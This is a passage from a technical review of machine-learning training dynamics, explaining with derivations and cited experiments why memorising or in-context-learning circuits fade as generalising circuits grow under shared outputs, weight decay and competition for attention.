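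This also holds when training on small random batches, since a push that is never negative on any single example cannot be negative on a batch. A slow mechanism that uses some of the same weights could change this, because training might then alter the pattern $o_j$ itself.

Both standard cases of fading come close to meeting the condition. In grokking, the memorising mechanism is right on all the training examples. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 task, the input always contains the right label to copy, so a head that matches and copies accurately is always right. If the fast and slow solutions were coupled only through the shared output, the slow one could outgrow the fast one but could not suppress it.

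### A fast mechanism that is sometimes wrong

Real mechanisms make mistakes, and those mistakes push their strength down. Suppose there are two answers, and the fast mechanism has a margin of +1 on 95% of the training examples and −1 on the other 5%. By itself, it grows until the upward push from the examples it gets right balances the downward push from those it gets wrong. The two balance when it assigns its preferred answer a probability of 95%, at a strength of $\ln 19$, or about 2.94.

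Next, add a slow mechanism that gives the right answer a lead of $s$ on every example. The two pushes on the fast mechanism balance when

$$\frac{0.95}{1 + e^{\,s + a}} = \frac{0.05}{1 + e^{\,s - a}}$$

For large $s$ the ones in the denominators no longer matter, which leaves $e^{2a} = 19$ and a strength of 1.47, exactly half the original value (own derivation). Most of the loss happens while the slow mechanism is still modest:

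| Lead from the slow mechanism | Strength at which the fast one settles | Probability it gives its answer when the slow one is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 95% |
| 1 | 2.17 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 3 | 1.57 | 83% |
| 5 | 1.49 | 82% |
| very large | 1.47 | 81% |

The fast mechanism's strength falls because the slow mechanism changes how much extra strength worsens the fast mechanism's mistakes. When the fast mechanism is alone, the examples it gets wrong already have a residual of 95%, which extra strength can hardly raise. When a strong slow mechanism is present, every residual is small, and an extra unit of strength multiplies the residual on wrongly ranked examples by about 2.7 and divides it on the others by the same factor. This favours a lower strength, but still above zero, because the 95% of examples that the fast mechanism ranks correctly outnumber the 5% it ranks wrongly.

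The decline is also slow. If the fast mechanism is still at 2.94, the net downward push on it is 0.0053 when the slow mechanism's lead is 5, and 0.00004 when the lead is 10. If the slow mechanism's lead is a single trained strength, it grows with the logarithm of time, and the fast mechanism's remaining distance from 1.47 shrinks no faster than about $1/t$ (own derivation). In the upkeep model, the fast mechanism instead decays exponentially to zero.

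Squared loss suppresses the fast mechanism more than cross-entropy does. If the fast mechanism is imperfect, squared loss removes it completely once the slow one matches the target. Cross-entropy sets no target for the correct answer's lead in score over the other answers, so extra support for the correct answer always reduces the loss a little.

The fast mechanism could still fall to zero if the slow mechanism is weaker on the 5% of examples where the fast one is wrong, because those examples would keep a larger residual and count for more. A slow lead 2.94 lower on those examples would be enough to eliminate the fast mechanism (own derivation). But the larger residual also pushes the slow mechanism to improve there, so the gap should narrow if training continues and the slow mechanism can fit these examples.

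Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on a task with this structure. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. In one version, the product of ten particular entries determines the label, and the product of four others agrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The four-entry product is the fast mechanism because it is quicker to learn but unreliable. Setting $\lambda = 0.95$ gives the 5% example. Qiu and colleagues derive the same lone strength, $\ln(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$. In their two-layer network of 100 neurons, the two products occupied largely separate groups of neurons, which supports the view that the two contributions are added at the output.

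When $\lambda$ was high, the fast feature survived extended training. Its neurons kept their weights in both layers, even with regularisation, and the researchers could still read the feature out after retraining the last layer. When $\lambda$ was around 0.6, both the weights and the readout declined as the network learned the reliable feature. The persistence at high $\lambda$ fits the prediction that the output removes only part of a mostly correct mechanism. But the formula predicts halving at every $\lambda$, so it does not explain why the outcomes differed so much.

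Qiu and colleagues write that the fast feature's optimal strength tends to zero as the reliable feature's strength grows without limit, but their loss formula does not give this result. The formula is the loss from the 5% example with a general $\lambda$. Minimising it at any fixed, large strength of the reliable feature again gives the fast feature half the strength it would have alone (own derivation).

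### Starvation runs from early to late

So far we have treated the slow mechanism as already present, but it first has to grow, and the coupling slows that growth. In the 5% example, the average residual is 50% before training and 9.5% after the fast mechanism has settled, so the slow one receives only 19% of the push it would otherwise get. Qiu and colleagues prove the general version for their task, in which the push is multiplied by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. In their experiments, the time needed to learn the reliable feature changed little until $\lambda$ passed a threshold, then rose steeply. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, though, the network eventually learned the reliable feature perfectly.

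*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It found that a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of a feature present in only some of them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a broader account, starting with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line separates the classes, a network with 500 hidden neurons uses both coordinates and learns a curved boundary. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes, so the horizontal coordinate alone can separate them. The network then ignores the vertical coordinate and draws its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

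The formal definition concerns where training ends. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, and let $z_j^*$ be the network's response to feature $j$ once training has converged. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that a stronger $i$ means a weaker final response to $j$. *Gradient Starvation* proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the two overlap slightly across the examples. The proof assumes cross-entropy loss with weight decay, and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters. The proposed remedy replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. The penalty holds back the response to the strong feature, which leaves some residual for the weak one.

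By definition, a slow mechanism can starve a fast one only if the slow one is stronger. But in a network that is linear in its parameters, the stronger feature is learned first, because $s_i^2$ also sets how quickly the response to feature $i$ grows. The feature learned early therefore starves the one learned later, which is the reverse of what fading requires. Starvation helps explain why the slow mechanism takes so long to appear, but complete starvation would prevent any takeover.

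A recent theorem about ICL has the same direction. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict the second item of a pair that had appeared earlier in the input. Common items usually come with the same partner, so the network can recall it from the weights. A fraction $f_r$ of the questions involve rare items that it never meets twice, and a fraction $f_v$ of the questions about common items have an unusual partner. Recall requires the network to adjust its weights in only one direction, while ICL requires three, and recall emerges first. Once recall has become fully confident, the gradient on the ICL circuit is multiplied by approximately

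$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

which is the share of the data that recall doesn't solve. If 20% of the questions involve rare items and 10% of the rest have unusual partners, ICL keeps 28% of its gradient. If both fractions are zero, it keeps essentially nothing.

ICL is the slow mechanism in this task but the fast one in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Starvation therefore favours whichever mechanism is already working, whether that is recall or ICL.

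### Independent circuits and a one-sided pull

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) develops this view most fully for ICL, including its eventual loss. Nguyen and Reddy gave each of $K$ random items a label of +1 or −1, showed the network 100 labelled items, and then repeated one of them without its label. The network could copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. It memorised the labels and never acquired ICL when $K$ was well below about 10,000, but did acquire ICL when $K$ was well above that. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random start, and few runs fell between the two outcomes.

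Nguyen and Reddy's model treats the two sub-circuits as largely independent. An attention head finds the matching item and produces one logit. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of ordinary layers, receives only the unlabelled item and produces another. The network adds the two logits. Nguyen and Reddy assumed this separation because it reproduces the transformer's behaviour; they did not derive it from the architecture. The circuits compete only because each learns from the loss that the other has not yet "explained away".

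Two numbers describe the attention head: $\beta$, how sharply it picks out the matching item, and $w$, how strongly it passes on the copied label. Early in training, with $N$ items in the context, they grow approximately as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the MLP. As the MLP memorises, $c_1$ falls and the learning described by both equations slows down. If memorisation finishes first, ICL never forms, but if ICL forms first, it reduces the signal for memorisation by a factor of about $e^{-w}$.

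The network learned ICL at item counts that its memorising circuit could have handled given more time, contrary to the common explanation that networks learn ICL when they have too many labels to store. Nguyen and Reddy tested that explanation by training the MLP alone on between 500 and 50,000 items and adding up $c_1$ over the whole of training. If the MLP had run out of capacity, $c_1$ would have levelled off above zero and the total would have grown without limit. The total stayed finite across this range, which extends to about five times the threshold for ICL.

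The total grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, and the time needed to acquire ICL grows in proportion to the context length $N$. Setting the two equal gives a threshold that rises as $N^{1.43}$. The measured exponent in the transformer was 1.41, which strongly supports a race between the circuits in this network, although Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may matter in others.

The race determines which circuit forms first, but it doesn't make ICL decline. After ICL has formed, their theory reduces to

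$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c_3\, e^{-w} - \lambda_w w$$

where $c_3$ measures how much the MLP has still to memorise and $\lambda_w$ is the strength of the weight decay on $w$. The first term comes from the shared output and is never negative, in line with the general result for a mechanism that is always right. Without the second term, $w$ keeps growing ever more slowly and ICL is permanent. Nguyen and Reddy say explicitly that their model needs some regularisation, however small, for ICL to be transient.

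With the decay included, $w$ settles where $w e^w = c_3/\lambda_w$. For $\lambda_w = 0.001$, this gives an ICL strength of 5.2 when $c_3$ is 1, 1.7 when it is 0.01, and 0.09 when it is 0.0001 (own calculation). Memorisation lowers $c_3$, and weight decay then reduces the strength of ICL. The shared output is still essential, because the same decay would leave ICL at 5.2 if the MLP memorised nothing.

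They also deliberately made the weight decay uneven. The transformer lost ICL when they regularised the attention head more heavily than the MLP, whose weight decay was otherwise set at a negligible $10^{-10}$. Stronger decay on the attention layer made ICL fade sooner, and in some runs where ICL did form, it had not declined by the end of training. Memorisation therefore replaced ICL partly because weight decay barely penalised it. The experiments don't explain why memorisation should replace ICL when one decay rate applies to the whole network.

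Their most direct check on the additive model compares two losses while ICL fades. On new items, a working ICL circuit has a loss of about $e^{-w}$. On familiar items with no match in the context, the attention head copies an essentially arbitrary label, which is wrong half the time and costs about $w/2$ on average. It follows that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \mathcal{L}_{\text{ICL}}$$

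while ICL is still strong. The transformer's losses followed this relation closely, together with its mirror image after memorisation had taken over. The fit supports treating the circuits as separate contributions to one logit. It can't identify what weakens ICL, because the relation would hold for any cause that lowers $w$.

### When the outputs share a fixed total

The sign argument assumes that each mechanism can grow without taking anything from the other. This fails if the network averages their predictions instead of adding their logits. The gate in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Reddy's later work with Gibson and Cui, does this:

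$$\hat{\pi} = \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1 - \vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Here $\hat\pi_a$ and $\hat\pi_b$ are the probabilities that two circuits assign to the correct answer, and the gate $\vartheta$ sets their shares. One share can grow only if the other shrinks, even without weight decay. (Softmax inside an attention head also imposes a fixed total, but over input positions.) The gate moves towards whichever circuit assigns the correct answer more probability, and each circuit's own gradient is scaled by its share. If the two predict equally well, the gate does not move. An averaging gate can therefore displace a fast-learned mechanism only if that mechanism fits the training data less well than the other (own derivation).

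The circuits in that study are unequal in this way. The network reads sequences from $K$ random processes with ten states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The generalising circuit estimates the transition probabilities by counting what followed each state in the input. The memorising circuit identifies which of the $K$ processes produced the sequence and retrieves that process's transition probabilities. Counts from a limited sequence give imprecise estimates, so the memorising circuit can reach a lower training loss.

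Below about 94 processes, the network memorises without ever forming the generalising circuit. Two interventions showed that this threshold depends on how quickly the network learns the generalising circuit relative to memorising. Slowing the learning of the generalising circuit, without changing what the network computes, roughly doubled the threshold. Supplying the identity of the process, which speeds up memorisation, raised it about tenfold. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000 processes, the generalising circuit forms first and later fades, after a delay that grows steeply as the number of processes, $K$, approaches the upper limit. Above that limit, the circuit appears to persist.

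The researchers attribute the upper limit to how many processes the memorising circuit can store and retrieve. Capacity may therefore determine whether ICL disappears in this network, although Nguyen and Reddy ruled it out as the reason ICL appeared in theirs. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the corresponding limit by a factor of ten.

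The gate is a simplified explanation of the lower threshold, and the experiments do not show that it also causes the later replacement. The full circuits also share the second attention layer, which comes before the output. The generalising circuit needs this layer to pick out particular positions in the sequence, while the memorising circuit needs it to average over all of them.

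## Second view: weight decay supplies the competition

If a fast mechanism is right on every training example, the shared output can slow its growth but cannot shrink it. Weight decay can shrink it, and Varma and colleagues explain grokking by the effect of weight decay on circuits that differ in efficiency.

Larger logits lower the cross-entropy loss even when every training answer is already right, but they usually require larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Each circuit grows until the gain from larger logits balances the added penalty. An efficient circuit produces larger logits from the same parameter norm, so it reaches this balance at a higher strength. If a more efficient circuit develops late, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the earlier one. Varma and colleagues describe this as a reallocation of parameter norm.

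They argue that three conditions together are enough for grokking: one circuit generalises while another only memorises, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it develops more slowly.

### The simulation and its two controls

To check that these conditions suffice, Varma and colleagues used the simulation introduced earlier, in which training adjusts only the weights $w_G$ and $w_M$ of two lookup tables. There are 113 possible answers, and both tables are right on the training examples. Each weight is the product of two subweights. One starts at zero, and the other starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising one. The generalising table learns slowly because the gradient on each subweight is proportional to the other subweight in the pair, and its starting value is low. Efficiency is measured by $P$, the norm a table needs for a weight of 1, which is set to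 1 for the generalising table and 2 for the memorising one.

The memorising table fitted the training data first. The generalising table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising table, while the total norm fell.

In one control, the researchers raised the generalising table's cost to 4, which made it slower and less efficient. The table never grew, and test loss stayed high. In the other control, they restored its cost of 1 and gave both tables the same starting subweights. Test loss then fell together with training loss, with no delay. In this simulation, slow learning produces the delay, and efficiency determines whether the replacement happens. The researchers chose the costs, so the result shows that the explanation is coherent but does not show whether real circuits have such costs.

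### How the minimum divides the weight

Whether the inefficient circuit disappears or only shrinks depends on how quickly its norm grows with its output. Varma and colleagues take their formula from a network of $\kappa$ layers without biases, whose units pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Multiplying every parameter in such a network by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. To scale a circuit's output by $w$, the parameters must therefore grow by a factor of $w^{1/\kappa}$, which gives the scaled circuit a norm of $w^{1/\kappa}P$. The total loss becomes

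$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\Big(\sum_i w_i C_i\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i w_i^{2/\kappa} P_i^2$$

where $C_i$ stands for the logits of circuit $i$ at a weight of 1.

Their Theorem D.4 assumes that all the circuits give identical logits on the training examples. The training loss then depends only on the total weight, so moving a little weight from one circuit to another has no effect on the fit. Only the decay term changes, and an extra unit of weight on circuit $i$ costs

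$$\frac{\alpha}{\kappa}\, P_i^2\, w_i^{\,2/\kappa - 1}$$

If $\kappa$ is greater than 2, the exponent is negative, so each extra unit of weight adds less to the weight decay penalty the more weight a circuit already has. The minimum therefore puts all the weight on the circuit with the lowest $P$. At $\kappa = 2$, each extra unit on a given circuit adds the same penalty, and the minimum again puts all the weight on the circuit with the lowest $P$.

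If $\kappa$ is below 2, the cost of an extra unit starts at zero and rises. It always pays to give every circuit at least a little weight, and the minimum is where the unit costs are equal. Setting them equal gives

$$w_i \propto P_i^{-\frac{2\kappa}{2-\kappa}}$$

The decay strength $\alpha$ cancels out. Stronger decay lowers the total weight but does not change how the circuits divide it.

The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$, which makes the exponent 2.4/0.8, or 3. The memorising table costs twice as much norm, so at the minimum it keeps $2^{-3}$, or one eighth, of the generalising table's weight. The result is sensitive to $\kappa$ (own calculation, for the same costs of 1 and 2):

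| $\kappa$ | Exponent | Memorising weight as a fraction of generalising weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1/64 |
| 1.8 | 18 | about 1/260,000 |
| 2 or more | – | 0 |

With the simulation's constants in the loss above, the memorising table would settle at a weight of 7.4 by itself. When the generalising table is also available, the minimum is at 7.8 for the generalising table and 0.98 for the memorising one (own calculation). Competition therefore weakens the memorising table by 87% but does not eliminate it. The remaining weight does little harm on test inputs. The wrong answer it supports gets a probability of 0.1%, compared with 0.04% for any other wrong answer and 96% for the right one.

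The earlier models of fading also fit this scheme. In the two-weight competition model, squared norm is proportional to output, so $\kappa = 2$, which explains why that model leads to exclusion. Nguyen and Reddy's ICL strength is a single parameter under direct decay, so $\kappa = 1$, and it shrinks without reaching zero.

### What the theorem leaves out

Real circuits are unlikely to give identical logits on every training example. If the memorising circuit is stronger on a few examples that the generalising circuit handles badly, moving weight away from the memorising circuit worsens the fit on those examples. The training loss then favours keeping the memorising circuit, an effect that the theorem leaves out.

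The decay term also sums the circuits' squared norms as if they shared no parameters. If both circuits use the same embedding, weakening one does not reduce that embedding's norm.

The theorem locates the minimum but does not describe how training gets there. In the simulation's first control, for example, with costs of 4 and 2, the formula gives the generalising table one eighth of the memorising table's weight, but Varma and colleagues report that the generalising table never grew in the run.

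For $\kappa$ below 2, the gap between the minimum and the path is mostly a matter of training time, because under cross-entropy the loss has a single minimum, which training should approach from any positive starting weights. Above 2, the problem is more serious, because the weight-decay penalty rises infinitely steeply as a circuit's weight leaves zero (own derivation). Decay therefore pushes a very weak generalising circuit back to zero, and a network that only memorises is already at a local minimum. The same threshold appears in the three-weight competition model. The theorem therefore predicts complete exclusion in most of the range where it is hardest to explain how the generalising circuit gets started. Values above 2 are not unusual, since $\kappa$ counts layers in the network that inspired the formula.

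### Why more data favours the generalising circuit

So far, we have only assumed that the generalising circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues derive this from how efficiency changes with the size of the training set. Adding an example cannot make a trained classifier more efficient on average, because a more efficient one would already have been the better solution for the smaller set. A circuit that already predicts the new example correctly doesn't need to change, so the generalising circuit's efficiency should stay constant as the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to store almost every new example separately, which takes more norm, so its efficiency should fall. The two are equally efficient at what the researchers call the critical dataset size. Below that size, memorisation is more efficient.

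They tested this on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113, by training networks that contained only one kind of circuit. For memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which have no rule to find, and so attributed the entire norm of these networks to memorisation. For the generalising circuit, they trained on large datasets and kept networks in which the rotation solution produced more than 95% of the size of the logits. They then varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, and compared the norms of networks with similar logits.

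The norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorising networks but not in the generalising ones. This is direct evidence for the central premise, though efficiency varied considerably between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones. The comparison also assumes that memorising random labels takes about as much norm as memorising the answers to real sums.

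*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports a similar dependence on data in a model trained on arithmetic with integers written in different number bases. Every run fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. With enough training integers, the model reached 90% accuracy on new ones at about the same time. With fewer, accuracy either rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps or stayed below 90%. The boundary lay between 4,000 and 8,000 integers in base 8 but near 500 in base 6. It only loosely matches the critical dataset size, which is supposed to separate networks that eventually generalise from those that never do, rather than fast generalisation from slow.

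*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) repeated the modular addition experiments with networks of different widths and found that wider ones needed less data to generalise almost perfectly. The argument about storing examples doesn't predict this, because it doesn't cover how width affects either circuit's efficiency.

Width also affects the third condition, that memorisation comes first. Song and Ye saw some small models generalise without delay even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise, which resembles the simulation's equal-speed control. They extrapolated the two learning times and predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no model size would grok in every run. They found five exceptions between 173 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

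### Making a network forget the rule

Varma and colleagues used the critical dataset size to predict a behaviour they called ungrokking, which, as far as they knew, no one had reported. If a network that has already grokked is trained further on a dataset below the critical size, memorisation becomes the more efficient solution and should take over.

They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until test accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset of them. If the subset was large enough, the networks kept the rule. Below a fairly sharp threshold in subset size, accuracy on the removed sums dropped to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining sums stayed perfect.

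This is strong evidence that something other than the shared output weakened the rule. The networks saw no new examples or changed answers, and the rule still worked on every sum they were trained on, so the output alone could not have weakened it. The result also shows that a circuit's age does not give it lasting protection, because here the established circuit generalises and the newer one memorises.

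Varma and colleagues also predicted that final test accuracy would not depend on the strength of the decay, because $\alpha$ cancels out of the theorem. The accuracy curves for different decay strengths almost coincided. In nine further tasks, involving modular arithmetic and permutations, many networks also lost the rule, and in most tasks the boundary again did not depend on decay strength.

Test accuracy could fall because the generalising circuit was suppressed or because it was only outgrown. To distinguish these, the researchers split the logits of the final networks into a part due to the rotation solution and a remainder. Among networks with similar total norm, the ratio between the two parts changed steadily with dataset size and ranged over six orders of magnitude. As far as the split can be trusted, this suggests that norm really shifted from one circuit to the other.

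### Evenly matched circuits

If the circuits are about equally efficient, the network might settle on a mixture of them and generalise only partly. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking. Their theory allows it but doesn't require it, since the network could also settle on just one circuit.

They trained ten networks from scratch at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. They expected random variation to produce a close match in some runs. At least 6 of the 200 networks showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as its norm suddenly dropped.

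The researchers suspect training had found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit. They also guess many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised completely with longer training. If so, the six runs may have been slow transitions rather than stable mixtures, which makes them weaker evidence than ungrokking.

The two experiments also give different critical dataset sizes. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples ended at roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that had first learned the rule from the full dataset ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If relative efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical dataset size is oversimplified, because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. Training history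 would also matter if the loss had several local minima, as the theorem's formula implies for $\kappa$ above 2 (own inference).

### The limits of the measurements

Splitting the logits into two parts requires knowing what the rotation solution produces. For modular addition, its logits are sums of cosines at a few frequencies, so the researchers projected the network's logits onto all such patterns. They had no comparable description of memorisation, so they attributed the rest of the logits to it.

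They list several flaws in this method. On the training data both circuits favour the right answer, so their logits are correlated, and the projection can capture part of the memorising circuit's contribution. The method tends to overestimate the generalising circuit and underestimate the memorising one. It also tracks only the size of the correct logit, although the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others.

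One measured grokking run was less tidy than the simulation. The norm peaked by step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. Between then and step 1,500, the norm fell while the correct logits of both circuits rose. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500. For more than a thousand steps, the memorising circuit was apparently becoming both stronger and more efficient, which a fixed $P$ for each circuit cannot represent. Varma and colleagues suggest that training may have been removing parameters that served no purpose.

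They also call their explanation incomplete, because it depends on weight decay and networks sometimes grok without it. They suspect that some other effect of training acts in the same direction. They note that parameter norm is only one constraint on a network, along with the need to fit the data, limited room in the internal signals that pass between layers, and interference between circuits. Their account also needs two well-separated groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. They consider this separation less likely in a large network trained on varied data.

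### From the minimum to the path

Two theoretical papers describe the path that training takes after the network has fitted its data, which the theorem omits. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with very weak decay has two phases. The parameters first move almost as if there were no decay, until they reach a set of solutions that fit the data. After a time proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength, they drift along this set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. *The Geometry of Grokking* independently reached a very similar result.

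The simplest example in *The Geometry of Grokking* also shows how weight decay can weaken one component while the output stays almost the same. The model is $\hat y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its only training example is $1 + 1 = 2$. Starting from −1 and 1, the weights quickly reach 0 and 2, which fits the example but is not addition. They then move slowly towards 1 and 1, so the second weight halves while the output on the training example hardly changes. The two weights are interchangeable on that example and weight decay penalizes them equally, and the theorem gives the same even split for two equal circuits at $\kappa = 1$ (own inference).

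Neither proof requires separate circuits, so the question of shared parameters doesn't arise. But the proofs do not cover the usual case of grokking. *The Geometry of Grokking* assumes squared loss. Boursier and colleagues assume that the parameters would converge if trained without decay. This excludes classification tasks that the network can solve perfectly, because cross-entropy then makes the parameters grow without bound. They also note that their result concerns only the norm and doesn't by itself imply any improvement on the test data.

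In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) claims to derive the efficiency hypothesis from the training equations of a two-layer network. In his analysis, the output layer first fits the labels using the hidden layer's random features. Weight decay prevents an exact fit, leaving a small error roughly proportional to the decay strength. This error carries the information that the hidden layer needs to learn better features. Each hidden neuron then moves towards the feature that responds most strongly to the labels for a given weight size, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. These features generalise only if there is enough data. In Tian's experiment on addition modulo 71, networks grokked with a decay of 0.0002 but not without decay.

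Weight decay matters here because it preserves a residual, as upkeep does in the competition equations. It has a different role in the theorem. Memorisation also helps the later solution at first, because the hidden layer gets no useful signal until the output layer has fitted the data. If this holds in deeper networks, memorisation and the later solution do not compete at the start.

### Does the norm have to fall?

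Much of the recent argument is about the total norm. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked it in 20 training runs, 14 of which had a substantial delay. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it memorised. The rate at which the norm fell predicted how long grokking took, but the norm at memorisation did not.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that a correlation like this could arise in either direction. A smaller norm may lead to the general solution, or finding that solution may allow the norm to shrink. The paper attributes grokking mainly to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the parameters. Weight decay raises this rate by making the parameters smaller. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) rejects Varma and colleagues' account more directly,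 because it found networks that grokked without weight decay while their norm rose. But it compares the final norm with the initial one, whereas efficiency concerns the norm needed for a given logit. A network can become more efficient while its norm and its logits both grow.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, intervened on the norm. They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59 and first measured its norm when it grokked normally. They then repeated the training, and from a point after memorisation they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The network grokked at every level, but the median time differed greatly:

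| Norm held at | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 of the usual value | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Changing the learning rate eightfold altered the time much less, by a factor of about two at the highest norm. A single rescaling had little effect because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

Grokking therefore does not require the total norm to fall. This rules out a critical norm that the network must reach, but it is compatible with the efficiency explanation. A fixed total norm is a limited resource, since one circuit can gain norm only if others lose it. The theorem's division of weight doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so it is the same at any fixed norm (own derivation). The longer delay at high norm is also plausible on this view, because a larger norm lets the memorising circuit produce larger logits, which leaves less residual to train its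 successor. Truong and colleagues do not derive the delay, and they did not measure or manipulate the circuits.

They also found an exception in models with layer normalisation, which many transformers use to rescale their internal signals to a standard size. In a one-layer attention model of this kind, fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the grokking time by at most a factor of two. When they removed the normalisation, the strong effect returned. Layer normalisation cancels a change in the scale of the weights before it, so shrinking those weights reduces the norm without reducing the logits. The relation between norm and output that the theorem depends on therefore does not hold for these weights (own inference).

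The Euclidean norm may not be the only relevant penalty either. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) shows that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights can also produce grokking, often while the Euclidean norm grows. Some of this fits Varma and colleagues' theorem, which they prove for a family of norms. For the sum of absolute values, a common penalty for encouraging sparse weights, exclusion begins at $\kappa = 1$ instead of 2.

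*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests a different part of the account by changing the learning rule. After a network has fitted its data, its parameters can still move in some directions without changing the training outputs, so the loss doesn't stop decay from removing weight in those directions. The paper's modified rules add a push unrelated to the loss. A fixed push held weight in place in these directions, and the network fitted the training set but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. When the push varied from step to step or faded away, the network grokked. Across nine configurations, the amount of weight left in these directions at the end of training separated the networks that generalised from those that did not. This supports the claim that decay must be able to remove unneeded weight. It does not show that the weight belonged to a less efficient circuit, because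 the measurement doesn't compare how much norm each circuit needs to produce the same logit.

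## Third view: the mechanisms compete for the same components

In the third view, two mechanisms compete when both need the same component, such as an attention head, for different jobs. The slow mechanism can then grow only by changing weights that the fast one depends on. This would weaken the fast mechanism even if it gives the correct answer on every training example, which a shared output alone cannot do. A shared output or a penalty on the norm, by contrast, couples the mechanisms wherever they sit in the network.

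### Shortage or conflict

Mechanisms can compete for components because of a shortage or a conflict. In a shortage, the network has too few heads, dimensions or parameters to hold both mechanisms at full strength. Extra capacity should then relieve the competition. Ding and colleagues, for example, saw more frequencies survive in larger embeddings. In a conflict, the network may have capacity to spare, but one part would have to do two incompatible things at once. Extra capacity then helps only if training moves one of those jobs to another part.

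The mechanisms can compete for heads, directions or layers. An attention head copies information between input positions. It has only one set of attention weights at each position, so it cannot attend fully to both the preceding item and the current one.

Directions matter because each mechanism writes its signal as a pattern across the list of numbers that each position carries from layer to layer. In the 2025 network of Singh and colleagues, that list has 64 numbers. If two mechanisms use the same pattern, later layers cannot separate their signals. If the patterns are only similar, each signal interferes with the other. Two random patterns over 64 numbers typically overlap by about 12%, so a network can carry more than 64 signals, but with some interference.

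A step that uses the result of another has to happen in a later layer. In-context learning by matching has two such steps. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the circuit, known as an induction head, for an input that contains A, then B, and later A again. A head in the first layer attends from B to the previous item and copies A's identity to B's position. A head in the second layer then attends from the second A to the position with the copied identity and predicts B. The circuit needs two layers because B and the second A initially share no information. In a two-layer network, only the first layer can do the previous-item step, so any mechanism that needs those heads to attend elsewhere conflicts with in-context learning.

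### Attention as a fixed budget

A head computes a score $s_i$ for every position it can attend to, and softmax turns these scores into shares $A_i$, just as it turns logits into probabilities. The shares sum to one, so a higher score for one position reduces every other share:

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial s_j} = -A_i A_j \quad (i \neq j)$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the previous position and the current one. If training raises the current position's score by 2, the previous position's share of attention falls from 50% to 12%, although that position's score hasn't changed. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) describes attention as a zero-sum resource for this reason.

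This budget is less strict than it sounds, because each head has its own. A small share can also carry a large signal, because the head multiplies each share by the information it copies. In the example, a fourfold increase in what the head copies from the previous position would offset the smaller share (own calculation).

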